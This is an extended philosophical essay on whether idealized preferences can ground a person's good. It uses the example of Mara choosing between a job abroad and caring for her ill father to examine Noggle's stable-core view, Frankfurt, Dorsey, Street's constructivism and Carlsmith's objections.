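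She could protect herself by swapping only for something better than what she has, but then the result would depend on which option she happened to hold first. A less restrictive policy is never to accept an option worse than one she has given up. She can swap A+ for S, but she must then refuse A. This policy never stops her from accepting an improvement. If an offer were better than her current option but worse than something she gave up, her current option would also be worse than what she gave up, and the policy would have stopped her from accepting it.

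This makes Mara's choices depend on the past, which one might object to. She could swap S for A if she had always planned to stay, but not if she has given up A+ for S, even though the two options in front of her are the same. This doesn't seem so strange, because someone who has turned down the better-paid job for her father's sake would need an explanation for leaving him to take the same job for less pay.

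The choice may also change what she values, if Carlsmith is right that some choices create a person's standards. Once Mara has chosen to stay, she may treat it as settled that her father comes before her career, and some resolutions that used to be acceptable no longer are. Carlsmith distinguishes choices like this from picking between two identical things, because the person is not indifferent between the options. He admits he has no worked-out account of how such choices avoid being arbitrary.

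### Which resolutions are acceptable

Everything so far depends on which rankings belong in K. If a point of love is worth *k* points of anything else, Mara's raw totals are 10 + 2*k* for the job, 8 for the book and 3 + 6*k* for staying. With the intersection rule, she can accept a range of values for *k* instead of choosing one.

| Acceptable weights | What follows about A, B and S |
|---|---|
| *k* from 1 to 1.5 | A is better than S, and S is better than B |
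| *k* from 1 to 3 | A and S are each better than B |
| *k* from 0.5 to 3 | A is better than B |
| Any weights on the three sentiments | Nothing |

A range is easier to defend than an exact number. But Mara still needs to know where the range ends, and she may not be able to say that if she can't say how much her father matters to her.

People also have many more than three sentiments. Suppose Mara has a slight fear of change, which favours keeping her present job. If an acceptable resolution may give this fear nearly all the weight, then J comes first in some ranking in K and is no longer worse than anything. Harriet's sadistic desire could likewise mean that her co-worker's doing well is not better for her. With enough sentiments, some sentiment favours almost every option, so hardly any option is better than another. Nishimura remarks that a method that never ranks one option above another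 makes no incorrect inferences but is "likely useless".

Bernheim and Rangel have the same problem with choices. They warn that if economists counted every choice a person might conceivably make, the conflicts could leave them with almost no guidance. They therefore allow economists to exclude some choices, such as those a person makes when someone has confused or manipulated her. But they accept that her choices alone can't settle every dispute about what to exclude. If Mara decides a month ahead to stay and then takes the job on the day, one economist may trust the decision she made at a distance, and another may trust the one she made when both options were in front of her. (In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim says he no longer agrees with all of his earlier positions.)

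Rabinowicz limits K to rationally permissible orderings, which might exclude a ranking that puts eating bricks first. But if that ranking is irrational whatever a person wants, then something other than her preferences helps determine what is good for her, and the account is no longer purely preference-based.

Carlsmith is less troubled by indeterminacy. He points out that some people are bald, even though it is indeterminate exactly who counts as bald. The plausible idealized versions of himself all reject torturing cats, just as they all reject eating bricks. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting procedure can still all reject one that would make everyone lose horribly.

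That seems right about cats, but the intersection rule requires complete agreement, so a single cat-torturing self in K would prevent the verdict. Carlsmith allows that a few of his idealized selves might disagree with most of the others, so perhaps it is enough for most of the rankings in K to agree. But if a simple majority is enough, Mara's cycle comes back, because two of her three rankings support each preference in it.

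A higher threshold would prevent this. A ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of three options, so the three preferences can't all appear in more than two-thirds of the rankings. To rule out cycles of four options, the threshold has to be three-quarters, and it approaches unanimity as the number of options grows. A threshold also requires a way of counting resolutions. Splitting one resolution into several similar ones could change the result, just as splitting Mara's independence into two sentiments changed the vote between the job and the book.

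A simpler explanation for the agreement about bricks may be that hardly anyone has a sentiment in favour of eating them. If resolutions can only change the weights of Mara's present sentiments, none will make eating bricks the best life for her. But idealization can also add and remove sentiments. An altruist who reads Carlsmith's novel becomes an egoist, and enough reflection of the wrong kind might leave Mara with no love for her father. If K includes resolutions like these, its members are much less likely to all agree on anything she now cares about. To exclude such resolutions, a theorist has to say which of her sentiments a resolution must leave in place.

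## Requiring a stable core of values before idealization

If the wrong kind of reflection could leave Mara with no love for her father, a theorist might rule that kind out. On this approach, a person has a stable core of values that make her who she is, and the results of an idealization bear on her good only if she keeps those values throughout. The approach might also answer the original challenge, because someone with a core has settled values for idealization to start from, however messy her other attitudes are.

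### From a wrench to an ideal observer

Noggle (1999) worked out a detailed version in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*. He first shows how a series of sensible corrections to people's desires can go too far. If someone wants a wrench only because he wrongly believes it will do the job, getting it won't help him, so discounting his desire seems obviously right. But Cathy, who would love a cat, doesn't want one because she wrongly thinks she is allergic, and lonely Dave has never thought of getting one. If we correct the first man's desire, it seems arbitrary not to correct Cathy's and Dave's lack of desire for a cat.

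Information alone doesn't always make people want what would benefit them. A man may believe his friends when they tell him opera would enrich his life, and still have no wish to go until he has heard some. He may even need a musical education before he can enjoy it. Someone else would find performing stand-up comedy very rewarding if she were less shy. So it seems we should ask what people would want if they had different experience, education and character.

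It is hard to stop there. Noggle might want a life of meditation if he had a more spiritual character, or leave philosophy for an M.B.A. if he had a more worldly one. A belief is correct if it is true, but nobody can call one of these characters correct without already knowing what would be good for Noggle. An ideal observer who took nothing for granted would have to consider Noggle's options from the point of view of everyone Noggle could become, including a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi.

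Noggle doubts that this observer's desires could matter to him in the way his own well-being does. He quotes Mark Johnston, who imagines learning that the ideal observer's evaluation differs from his own and replying, "So what?" This is close to Carlsmith's worry about galaxy Joe. Noggle thinks the problem arises because theorists borrowed their model from the study of knowledge, where better conditions for forming beliefs bring people closer to the truth. Removing whatever is peculiar to one person's outlook does no harm there, because the truth is the same for everyone. But what makes people well off can vary from person to person, so a theory that removes everything peculiar to a person has lost its connection with her.

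Noggle doesn't think a return to actual desires would help. An actual-desire theorist can claim that a cat is good for Dave because it satisfies his desire for companionship. But Dave doesn't, strictly speaking, desire a cat, just as someone who wants to see the morning star may have no desire to see Venus if she doesn't know they are the same. So the theorist has to count anything that *amounts* to what Dave wants as good for him, and then has to limit what qualifies. Someone who wants a minor political career could get one by converting to extreme racism and rising through the Ku Klux Klan. Noggle finds it intolerable to conclude that this would be good for everyone with modest political ambitions.

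### The web of self

Noggle's solution is to allow only corrections that preserve a person's integrity. By this he means that they preserve the concerns, attitudes and other mental states that constitute her psychological identity, roughly what her life is about. The neo-Nazi could be the same physical being as Noggle, but Noggle couldn't identify with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on integrity describes two ordinary ideas of integrity, a relation between the parts of oneself and a connection with acting morally, and Noggle needs only something like the first.

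Noggle picks out the attitudes that constitute someone's identity by adapting W. V. Quine's image of a web of belief, in which some beliefs lie closer to the centre than others. He pictures a person's beliefs and desires as a web of self, with her deepest convictions and most general desires near the centre. Some of these desires, such as those for love and achievement, are probably innate, while others, such as a commitment to honesty or to fighting oppression, are particular to her. These central desires, together with beliefs about how to achieve things, support the more specific desires further out. Whims and everyday perceptions come and go at the edge, usually with little effect on the centre. A desire belongs to the core if a person can't contemplate changing it without also contemplating changing who she is.

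The resulting rule is to correct the periphery and leave the core in place. This lets us correct the mistakes about the wrench and the allergy, and allow for at least some acquired tastes, without asking what anyone would want as a monk. Noggle thinks moderate correction also gives more definite answers. He compares working out what he would want after a radical conversion to guessing what he would want after a lobotomy, when it would be unclear how much of him was left to want anything.

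Enoch asked why anyone who thinks desires determine the good should correct them. A stable core of values gives the subjectivist an answer. Many of a person's peripheral desires serve her central ones badly because she is missing information. The subjectivist can correct them to bring her good closer to what she actually cares about most, without assuming that better-informed desires detect an independent good.

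Noggle argues that the connections between a person's attitudes make some attitudes more central than others, whereas Carlsmith's phrase "a jumbled, interconnected mess" makes those connections sound like part of the problem. Without them, no attitude would be more central than the rest. Because some attitudes support many others, they have a special status, which premise 3 of the challenge denies. The long-term studies of broad values fit this picture reasonably well, as do the results for the students whose ratings of job features shifted during a decision and mostly drifted back within a week.

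Still, an attitude's position is only a fact about how a person's attitudes are arranged, and someone could ask why it should give that attitude authority. Noggle answers that a question about a person's good has to be asked from within the outlook that makes her who she is. A central value needn't be wiser or nobler than a passing wish, but without it we would be asking about the good of a very different self. Centrality therefore seems to have a stronger claim to authority than intensity does, since an enraged driver can intensely want something that has almost nothing to do with who he is.

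False beliefs in the core pose a more awkward problem. Noggle includes religious and political convictions there, along with some scientific ones. Suppose a woman has built her life around a healer who is a fraud, and learning the truth would destroy her whole outlook. The rule seems to forbid correcting her belief because so much depends on it, though it readily allows correcting a false belief about a wrench. Noggle could reply that she has an even more central desire to help the sick, which the fraud frustrates. This is probably true of many people in her position, but someone whose devotion to the healer was most central would have no deeper desire to appeal to.

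### Other ways to pick out the core

Harry Frankfurt looked instead to higher-order attitudes. He argued in a 1971 paper that a person makes a desire her own by wanting it to be the one that moves her. On this view, Harriet's sadistic desire is not fully hers, because she wishes she didn't have it. Gary Watson objected that the wish is just another desire. Frankfurt later required a person to be wholehearted, which roughly means that her higher-order attitudes don't conflict with one another and that she has no interest in changing them.

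Noggle thinks higher-order desires usually reflect a person's core, which would explain why they often seem to represent what she values. When the two conflict, he gives priority to the core. Suppose Mara has arranged her life around her work for twenty years, then reads a persuasive book about the emptiness of careers and wishes for two weeks that she cared less about success. Noggle would still count success toward her good, which seems right when the wish will soon pass.

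Addiction is harder for Noggle to explain, because an addict may arrange his money, friendships and days around a drug he hates. In *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (1995), Noggle explains desires that seem to a person to come from outside herself as products of information that has become isolated from her normal beliefs. He therefore places them at the far edge of the web, however strong they are. This works for a bare craving, but less well for the life the addict has built around it, which is connected to nearly everything he believes. Noggle can answer that the addict has arranged his life around the drug without committing himself to it as an end. But then commitment matters as well as position in the web, which is closer to Frankfurt's view than Noggle seems to want.

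Dale Dorsey starts from valuing, which he distinguishes from desire. A burnt-out person may value her work without desiring to do it, and an addict may crave a drug he doesn't value. A higher-order desire can also conflict with what a person values. Brown (2023) explains in *A Plea for Prudence* that, on Dorsey's view, a person values whatever she would judge to be good for her if her conditions for judging were suitably improved. In Kelley's statement of the theory, in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, how much a person values a thing also depends on what she would believe in those conditions.

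Dorsey argues that both sides in the debate about idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. He uses it to identify what a person values, not to replace her values with better ones. This gives him a neat reply to Enoch. Like charging the watch, idealizing Mara's attitudes then makes sense because there is a correct answer, in this case about what *Mara* values. That answer is an independent fact about her psychology, so the subjectivist can track it without giving up subjectivism. But the reply works only if there is such a fact, and for some of Mara's choices there may not be one. Even in excellent conditions, she might believe that the job and staying with her father are each good for her but have no belief about which is better.

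According to Brown, Dorsey also thinks that a valued project which unifies events throughout a person's life has more value for her than she places on it. This could favour Mara's career over a new enthusiasm. It is less clear that it favours her career over her relationship with her father, which has lasted longer and runs through more of her life. Brown suspects that Dorsey is adjusting a subjectivist theory to fit intuitions that an objectivist could explain better. If projects have this extra value because they matter in themselves, he asks, why don't love, art and morality have it too?

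Valerie Tiberius also bases well-being on values, which she treats as fairly stable patterns of emotion, desire and judgement. A value is well integrated when these parts agree, so that the person cares about the thing, is drawn to it and endorses it on reflection. Tiberius adds that people should be able to fulfil their values together over time. Mara's love for her father and her ambition are both well integrated, since she feels them, acts on them and approves of them. The only reasons she can't fulfil them together are her father's illness and the location of a job. It would be strange to conclude from this that one of them was never really hers.

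Appealing to values has another advantage over appealing to desires. If a person most wants her life to go badly, satisfying that desire seems to make her life go well, which means the desire isn't satisfied. In *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, Davies (2023) thinks that views like Dorsey's and Tiberius's avoid this puzzle. But he describes a new paradox that affects them too, and argues that requiring a person's attitudes to be coherent or carefully considered doesn't remove it.

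### Mara's network with a protected core

Smith's demand for maximal coherence gave a poor result for Mara because each of the two most coherent sets required her to stop caring about something important. Suppose her core consists of the attitudes that success matters (W) and that what she owes her father matters (D), and keeping each one earns 2 extra points. Going abroad (G) and caring for him in person (C) earn no extra points, and the links between the four are unchanged.

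| Attitudes kept | Points from links | Extra points for the core | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, D, G | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| W, D, C | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| W, G | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| D, C | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| All four | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| None | 8 | 0 | 8 |

This is an improvement. Both of the best sets now include success and what she owes her father. Caring about nothing, which used to score the same as keeping all four attitudes, now scores well below the best sets. But she would go abroad under one of the best sets and stay at home under the other.

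Giving the core more weight can't break the tie, because Mara keeps both W and D either way. If keeping W earns *w* extra points and keeping D earns *d*, each of the two sets scores 9 + *w* + *d*, even if success matters ten times as much to her as what she owes her father. Each bonus must be more than 1 to make the core safe, but increasing it further doesn't affect her choice.

Changing the links between the core and the periphery can break the tie. The two sets differ only in which link they satisfy, the one from success to going abroad or the one from her debt to caring in person, so the stronger link decides. Suppose Mara learns that her father would be more comfortable with a trained nurse than with her, and the link between D and C falls from 3 to 2. Then W, D, G still scores 13 and W, D, C scores 12, so she should go. She has learned something about how to give her father what she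 owes him, but her core hasn't changed. This is the kind of correction Noggle had in mind, and it can settle a choice even when two core values seem to conflict. If what she learns about the nurse doesn't change the link, the tie remains.

We also need a reason to treat W and D as the core. Noggle gives no formula for centrality. If we add up the strengths of all an attitude's links, including the conflict, G and C get 7 each (3 + 4) and W and D only 5 (3 + 2). By that measure, Mara's core is the plan to go abroad and the plan to stay. If we count only support, W and D get 5 each and G and C get 3. This measure is closer to what Noggle means, since he thinks core attitudes support the others. It seems a fair choice, but the theorist has to make it, because the network alone doesn't determine which links count. Noggle allows in a footnote that a person may have more than one core, and that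 centrality may not be transitive. If it isn't, Mara's love could be more central than her ambition, her ambition more central than her independence, and her independence more central than her love, so none of the three would be the most central.

### Coherent cores and conflicted ones

Anyone who requires a stable core faces a dilemma about what that core is like.

Suppose a person's core values are coherent. A man cares above all about raising his children well, and everything else he wants either serves this goal or doesn't interfere with it. He might think a strict school would suit his daughter when it would make her miserable, or not realize how much he would enjoy singing in a choir. Idealization can correct both mistakes, so it still has some use. But such mistakes are mostly errors about means, plus a few tastes he hasn't discovered, and simpler versions of the account could already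 handle them. The challenge concerns people whose values are an unstructured mix, so it doesn't apply to him. His values, like Clippy's, are organized around one goal, though his takes longer to describe.

If a person's core values conflict, protecting them during idealization preserves the conflict. Noggle discusses a case like this, which Connie Rosati put to him. Randy has memorized Ayn Rand's *The Virtue of Selfishness* and arranged his life around its principles. Other people find him rude and dogmatic, and he badly wants friends. Noggle concludes that Randy has two incompatible core values, and that two things would improve his life but he can't have both. Noggle calls this tragic, but adds that nobody guaranteed that a person could realize every good at once.

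That much seems true, and a preference-based account can accept it. But Randy also wants to know whether to give up friendship or Rand. Noggle suggests that Randy try to fit most of his core values into a coherent outlook, using the values he isn't questioning to judge the ones he is. Noggle compares this to rebuilding a ship at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. If Randy also cares a lot about honesty and learning, and friends would help him with both, his own outlook gives him a reason to loosen his creed.

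Mara's case shows how this method can fail. Suppose her ambition, love and independence are all core values, and whenever two of them disagree about a pair of options, she follows the third. Between the job and the book, ambition favours the job and independence the book, so she follows love and chooses the job. Between the book and staying, independence favours the book and love staying, so she follows ambition and chooses the book. Between staying and the job, love favours staying and ambition the job, so she follows independence and chooses staying. She is back in her cycle, although at every step she used a core value she wasn't questioning.

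Most people probably fall somewhere between the two cases in the dilemma. A partly coherent core can rule out many lives without determining a single best one. Both of Mara's best sets include success and her debt to her father. So if she goes abroad, it will still be good for her to phone him every evening and pay for a proper nurse, and if she stays, it will still be good for her to keep up some of her work. These are substantive conclusions about her good that the unweighted network didn't support.

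A core can therefore help most when combined with a partial ordering, because it helps decide which resolutions of a person's conflicts the intersection rule should count. A resolution that leaves Mara with no love for her father, for example, is no longer acceptable. But the core has to be small enough to be plausible and specific enough to be useful. Noggle says that core desires usually have very general objects, which people can attain in many ways. A desire for achievement will survive almost any reflection partly because so many things would satisfy it, and for the same reason it doesn't determine which achievement Mara should choose.

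### People who remain divided

Frankfurt thought that someone who is ambivalent in this way, and wholeheartedly supports neither side, has no definite answer to what she really wants. He therefore agrees with the challenge about people like Mara, and adds that they should become wholehearted if they can. Cottingham gives a practical reason for this in *Integrity and Fragmentation*, arguing that a divided life is always unstable because unresolved conflicts may derail a person's plans. Drawing on psychoanalysis, he thinks a stable life requires a complex process of self-discovery.

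Self-discovery might help Mara a lot. She could find that she wants the job mostly to impress a rival, or that her reluctance to leave is partly a fear of failing abroad. But if she finds only that she loves her father and wants to succeed, Cottingham's argument gives her a reason to resolve the conflict but no reason to favor either side. Staying divided may also have some value. A daughter who goes abroad with no regret about her father has a more unified self than one who goes and misses him, but she may have lost something she was right to care about.

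Tiberius suggests the gentler option of keeping a value but reconsidering what would count as fulfilling it. Mara might come to think that she can be a good daughter by choosing a good nurse and visiting every month. This would weaken the link between her debt and caring in person, as new information did, but here only her interpretation changes. The danger is that she can also reinterpret success and decide that a modest job near home is achievement enough. Each reinterpretation keeps both core values, but they lead to different lives.

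Mara might also make a commitment. *The Normative Significance of Self* (Dorsey 2016) discusses the idea that a person's commitments and projects change what she has reason to do. Dorsey's example, adapted from Sartre, is a young man considering whether to join the Free French. Sartre's student had to choose between joining them and staying with his mother, a choice very like Mara's. If Mara commits herself to looking after her father, she may acquire a reason to refuse the next job offer that she didn't have before. That would explain how people come to have more settled values in middle age than at twenty. But she can't use a commitment she hasn't made to decide which commitment to make, so the core forms too late to guide her present choice.

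### Values instilled by oppression

Other people may also have instilled a person's stable core for their own benefit. Suppose Mara's parents taught her, but never her brother, that a good child gives up her own plans when a parent falls ill. She learned this so early that her friendships, religion and idea of a decent person grew up around it. Her sense of what she owes her father is then as central as an attitude can be. A rule that protects the core therefore protects this sense of duty, and by that standard she does less well if she leaves him.

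Noggle's account of desires that seem to come from outside a person won't exclude values instilled by oppression, because it applies only to desires that rest on isolated information. Successful oppression usually connects a value to everything else a person believes, and she may feel no distance from it.

One reply is to look for false beliefs. Perhaps her parents told her that women are naturally better at nursing, and she would feel differently if she knew this was false. This will often work, but the belief to be corrected may itself be near the centre of her web. And some instilled values don't depend on a factual mistake. She may know exactly why her parents treated her differently and still feel that she ought to stay.

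Someone might add a historical test that excludes any value a person would reject if she understood how she came to have it. This fits ordinary thinking about manipulation quite well. However, Mara has to judge her upbringing by some of the values she now holds, and if the upbringing was thorough, those values may lead her to approve of it. Excluding every value people were taught before they could question it would be too drastic, since that would remove most people's honesty and kindness as well as their deference. Dorsey's account faces a similar difficulty, because a member of a repressive community can sincerely believe that obedience is good for her.

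Noggle could also give a less comfortable reply: accept the result for well-being and criticize the value on other grounds. He thinks a theory of well-being should allow evil people to flourish by satisfying evil desires, and he could take a similar view of the dutiful daughter. He distinguishes the question of how well a life goes for the person living it from the question of which life is better to lead, and compares this to the difference between choosing a good chess move and choosing whether to play chess. Moral ideals and ideals of excellence help answer the second question. So we could say that staying is good for Mara as she is, and that it would have been better and fairer if her parents had raised her differently.

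This reply is consistent, but it gives up a lot. Many people who object to oppressive upbringings think that such upbringings harm the victim's own good, besides being unjust or making her less admirable. The reply also depends on a standard that doesn't come from Mara's preferences. A theorist who uses that standard only to compare lives from outside can keep a preference-based account of welfare, but the standard is harder to use in a preference-based account of everything Mara has reason to pursue.

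### Conversions that a person later welcomes

Noggle uses the neo-Nazi to show that a transformation can destroy a person's integrity. But the same rule applies in reverse to a neo-Nazi who could become a decent man. If his life is organized around hatred, the change conflicts with his present core values, and the rule implies that the decent man's later gratitude doesn't show that the change was good for the man he was. An appeal to full information is unlikely to persuade him either because, as Noggle observes, someone who holds a core value will typically believe that an ideal observer would hold it too.

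Bykvist's diagonal view gives the opposite answer, because it judges each life by how the person would feel while leading it. If the neo-Nazi would favour his life after converting more than he favours his present one, the change is better for him. This fits what converts often say about themselves. But a recruit indoctrinated into the movement may be equally grateful, and the view would then count his change as better for him too, unless we exclude his gratitude as inauthentic. Explaining what makes attitudes authentic was supposed to be the role of a stable core.

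Dorsey has a stricter rule for a person deciding whether to change her values. She can't count benefits that would come only from the values she would acquire through that decision. This stops her from improving her life just by learning to want what is easy to get. But the rule also seems to imply that taking up a hobby she is now indifferent to, because she expects to come to love it, is neither prudent nor imprudent, and many people would call that choice sensible.

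Some conversions begin inside the core. A man might leave a racist movement because he is loyal to a friend it threatens, and loyalty was already one of his central values. Like Randy when he doubts Rand, he criticizes one part of his outlook from another, and Noggle can count his conversion as only a partial departure from who he was. Smaller changes often look like this too. White (2023), in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, discusses someone who has spent much of her life apologizing when she wasn't wrong, and resolves not to be that person any more. The habit could have begun as a way of coping with tense situations. At first it may be connected to far more of her behaviour than her resolution is, so the habit seems more central in the web, while Frankfurt would favour the resolution if she is wholehearted about it. Noggle could reply that her wish for peace, or for self-respect, is more central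 than either.

Gradual change makes it harder to say what preserving the core requires. Noggle admits that no sharp line separates core from periphery, and that changes preserve integrity to different degrees. Suppose that each year a person replaces a tenth of her core values at random, and that any change preserving nine-tenths of them is acceptable. After seven years less than half of her original core remains, and after twenty years about an eighth. Each yearly change was acceptable, yet by then she may be as far from her original self as the monk is from Noggle.

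A theorist could compare each new self with the one just before it, but then a long enough series of small steps might lead to galaxy Joe. Comparing every later self with the original one prevents this. It also implies that if Mara grows in the ordinary way, what she will care about at sixty has little bearing on her good now. Most people would want some of that growth to count and would dread some of it, but they would differ on which parts.

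## Letting the person's own attitudes choose the procedure

If people differ over which changes in themselves they would welcome, perhaps each person should choose for herself how to reflect. Mara has views about how to make up her mind, as well as about jobs and fathers. On this proposal, the right idealization procedure for her is the one she trusts. That suits a preference-based account, because even the standard for correcting her attitudes would come from her.

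Suppose a week alone in a cottage and a long talk with her father both appeal to her as ways of deciding. Neither would involve any false beliefs, but the week alone would leave her wanting the job abroad (A), and the talk would leave her wanting to stay near him (S). She would in effect be choosing which life to lead by choosing how to decide.

### When she trusts more than one procedure

Carlsmith's first objection in *On the limits of idealized values* is that attitudes about procedure can conflict too. Mara's probably will, because they come from the same sentiments as her other attitudes. Her independence draws her to the cottage with a strength of 3, and her ambition with a strength of 2, since she could bring some work. Her love draws her to the talk with a strength of 6. A majority of her sentiments favours the cottage, but adding up the strengths puts the talk ahead by 6 to 5. She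 now needs a rule for choosing between these procedures, and her attitudes may conflict about that rule as well. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

A defender might reply that Mara already follows some method of working out her values, even if she couldn't describe it. She would then be unsure of her values only as someone is unsure of the product of two large numbers before multiplying them. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a method. What a person would do in a given situation may depend on the weather, her breakfast or what she has been reading. Mara might book the cottage on a sunny Monday and phone her father on a wet Tuesday. Someone could call one of these her method and the other noise, but that would be a strong claim to make on so little evidence. Asking her which choice represents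 her better may not help, since her answer could also change from day to day.

### Why attitudes about procedure should come first

Suppose instead that Mara clearly prefers to decide by spending a week alone, but she also wants to be with her father this week. On the proposal, her preference about how to decide determines the procedure, and the procedure determines whether her desire to be with him still counts. Carlsmith asks why this preference should have so much power over her other attitudes. Frankfurt's appeal to what a person endorses doesn't answer the question, because she may endorse both desires.

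Carlsmith thinks this problem may be minor. When Mara asks how to decide, her views about deciding are obviously relevant, just as her views about wine are when she orders it. But her views about deciding might also determine whether she goes on loving her father, which her views about wine don't normally do.

His next objection is harder to answer. If Mara's present views determine which procedure is right, she can't be mistaken about it. Yet people often criticize their methods because of the results. Suppose Mara learns that a week alone would leave her hardly caring about her father. She could treat this as a reason not to go, rather than as a discovery about what matters to her. Carlsmith thinks a person can test her method of reflection against everything else she cares about, just as she tests her principles against her judgments about particular cases.

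Other people's methods can also seem plainly mistaken, such as locking in comfortable falsehoods or happily looking at a pattern of pixels that reprograms whoever sees it. Saying that they wouldn't choose these methods if they had thought more carefully appeals to their idealized attitudes instead of their actual ones.

### Procedures that people endorse afterwards

The appeal to idealized attitudes is circular as it stands. It implies that the right procedure for Mara is the one she would choose after idealization, but we can't say which idealization is meant until we know the right procedure.

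A theorist could instead require that a procedure be self-ratifying, meaning that a person who went through it would then endorse it. After a week alone, Mara might think she had needed to get away from her father to see clearly, and that a talk would have put pressure on her. After the talk, she might think a week alone would have been a way of hiding from him. Both would then be self-ratifying, although they lead to different lives.

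Carlsmith mainly objects that self-ratification is too easy to achieve. Suppose Mara's employer runs a residential course that brainwashes recruits into caring only about the company. Its graduates want the job more than anything, so they are grateful for the course. People will ratify almost any procedure that instils a goal in them firmly enough, because they are usually glad of whatever made them care about the goal.

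The test can also give no answer, or a unique one. With two procedures there are four possibilities:

| Procedure she endorses after the week alone | Procedure she endorses after the talk | Self-ratifying |
|---|---|---|
| Week alone | Talk | Both |
| Talk | Week alone | Neither |
| Talk | Talk | Only the talk |
| Week alone | Week alone | Only the week alone |

In the second row, Mara is ashamed after the cottage that she didn't ask her father, but after the talk she feels that he steered her. The third row looks more promising, because she would endorse the talk after either procedure. But graduates of the company's course endorse only the course. If it is included, the talk and the course are both self-ratifying, and there is no procedure she would endorse whichever of the three she went through. A theorist can exclude the course only by relying on some other reason to think it a bad procedure.

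Carlsmith also considers mixing the two approaches, so that a person's actual attitudes pick a procedure and further reflection checks it. But it is hard to decide how much checking is enough. Suppose a theorist defines Mara's good as what she would want if ten copies of her thought for a thousand years, taking only steps that another ten copies would endorse after also thinking for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another level of checking. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

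In ordinary life Mara has a good reason to stop, because her father is ill and the employer wants an answer. But in Carlsmith's problem, the result of an ideal procedure is meant to *make* something good for her, not to estimate what is good, so any stopping point needs a justification that doesn't depend on deadlines.

Removing the deadlines might also change what she cares about. A reader of Carlsmith's essay points out that these imagined procedures often pause the rest of the world, so nobody gets sicker while the person thinks. People often form their strongest commitments because something is urgent. If Mara reflected for a thousand years while her father's illness was paused, she might lose much of what draws her to him now.

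### Street's practical standpoint

Sharon Street draws the standards from a person's own attitudes without asking that person to choose a procedure. As a metaethical constructivist, she thinks there are truths about reasons but that they depend on what people value. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, rejects the usual description of constructivism in terms of procedures and describes it in terms of a practical standpoint instead. Anyone who takes some things to be good or bad, or to be reasons for other things, has a practical standpoint. Mara has reason to do whatever follows from within her standpoint, given the facts.

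*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) explains what "follows" means here. A fact is a reason for a person if her judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from her other judgments about reasons. The rules of scrutiny come from what it is to judge that something is a reason. Suppose Joe says that he absolutely must get home by midnight, knows that he can do so only by catching the last train, and still says he has no reason at all to catch it. Street would say that he hasn't really judged that he must get home, just as a man without children isn't a parent. Nobody has to choose this rule about means and ends, so there is no regress of procedures for choosing it.

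Street applies this to judgments, not to desires. The blog post *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) recounts her example of a man who will die unless a surgeon amputates his diseased leg. He can want both to live and to keep the leg. But if he judges that he has conclusive reason to live, he has a reason to lose the leg, whether or not he wants to.

A person can therefore be wrong about her reasons, but Street writes that her mistakes "will, in the end, be on her own terms". Street imagines one simple creature that values only survival and another that values only death. If they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to leave it alone and the second has a reason to eat it, even if neither knows about the poison. Neither creature is mistaken in what it values, because it has no other value to test that one against. Mara can test each of her values against two others,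 but they don't agree.

When a person's standpoint conflicts with itself, Street suggests looking first for implicit judgments about how to trade one value against another. She also gives priority to the judgment that is more fundamental to the person. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* (Levy, 2019) describes Street's example of someone with a nut allergy who judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chili containing nuts and to live a long and healthy life. The judgment about her life takes priority because it supports and is supported by many more of her other judgments. This is close to what Noggle means by centrality. If neither approach works, Street accepts that the person faces a dilemma, though she suspects that many apparent dilemmas come from missing information.

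Her approach works well for the chili but less well for Mara. The experiments on pricing and choosing give little reason to expect Mara's implicit trade-offs to stay the same from one question to the next. Mara's love and ambition both affect most of her life, and in the version of her case where everything she learned confirmed what she had thought, she isn't missing any information.

Greif doubts that Street is entitled to give priority to the stronger judgment even in the easy cases. Suppose Joe values his long-term health and also enjoys smoking. If he reasons from the value of health, he should stop smoking, and if he reasons from the value of smoking, he should care less about health. Street wants him to begin with the value he holds more strongly. But if he begins with smoking, he may be valuing badly, but he is still valuing something. So the rule about stronger values isn't part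 of what it is to value, though the rule about the train may be. Greif concludes that Street needs a substantive norm here, which she had hoped to do without. If he is right, she still has to answer Carlsmith's question about why some attitudes get priority.

Levy finds a different problem. Suppose someone at a café judges, in full awareness, both that she ought to have the soup instead of the salad and that she ought to have the salad instead of the soup. On Street's view, neither counts as a real judgment, so neither gives her a reason. She holds both weakly, so Street can't choose between them by how deeply they are held. She does judge that she ought to have lunch, but Street's rule about means covers only necessary means, and the soup isn't necessary when the salad would do. Extending the rule to every sufficient means would give a hungry person some reason to kill herself, since that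 would also end her hunger. Levy thinks Street must therefore say that the customer has no reason to choose the soup and none to choose the salad, which is hard to believe if both are tasty and filling.

Mara can avoid this if she judges only that she has *some* reason to go and *some* reason to stay. Those judgments are consistent, and a constructivist can accept that there is no fact about which reason is stronger. Her cycle of comparisons is harder to handle. If avoiding cycles is part of judging one thing better than another, she hasn't judged the job better than the book, or made either of her other two comparisons. If it isn't, all three comparisons seem to hold, and whichever option she takes, she has more reason to take another.

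Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard expect more from the practical standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes their view as the most ambitious form of constructivism, because it makes moral obligations binding on all rational beings. Korsgaard argues that every agent must value humanity. Valuing humanity might prevent Mara from treating her father as a nuisance, but it is compatible with both going abroad and staying.

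### Making values by choosing

Street allows that some dilemmas may require a radical choice, one made for no reason at all. Carlsmith gives choice a larger role. On his view, a person makes the choices that create her standards throughout her reflection, not only at the end when she has all the information.

Suppose Mara believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets that information. When she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever a fully informed Mara would do. But she is now the fully informed Mara, and she would try to do what she should. She can escape this loop by simply choosing. Carlsmith grants that views based on desire may avoid the loop, since desires can arise without anyone deciding to have them. Still, he thinks that someone who only tries to match a better version of herself is missing an ability she needs.

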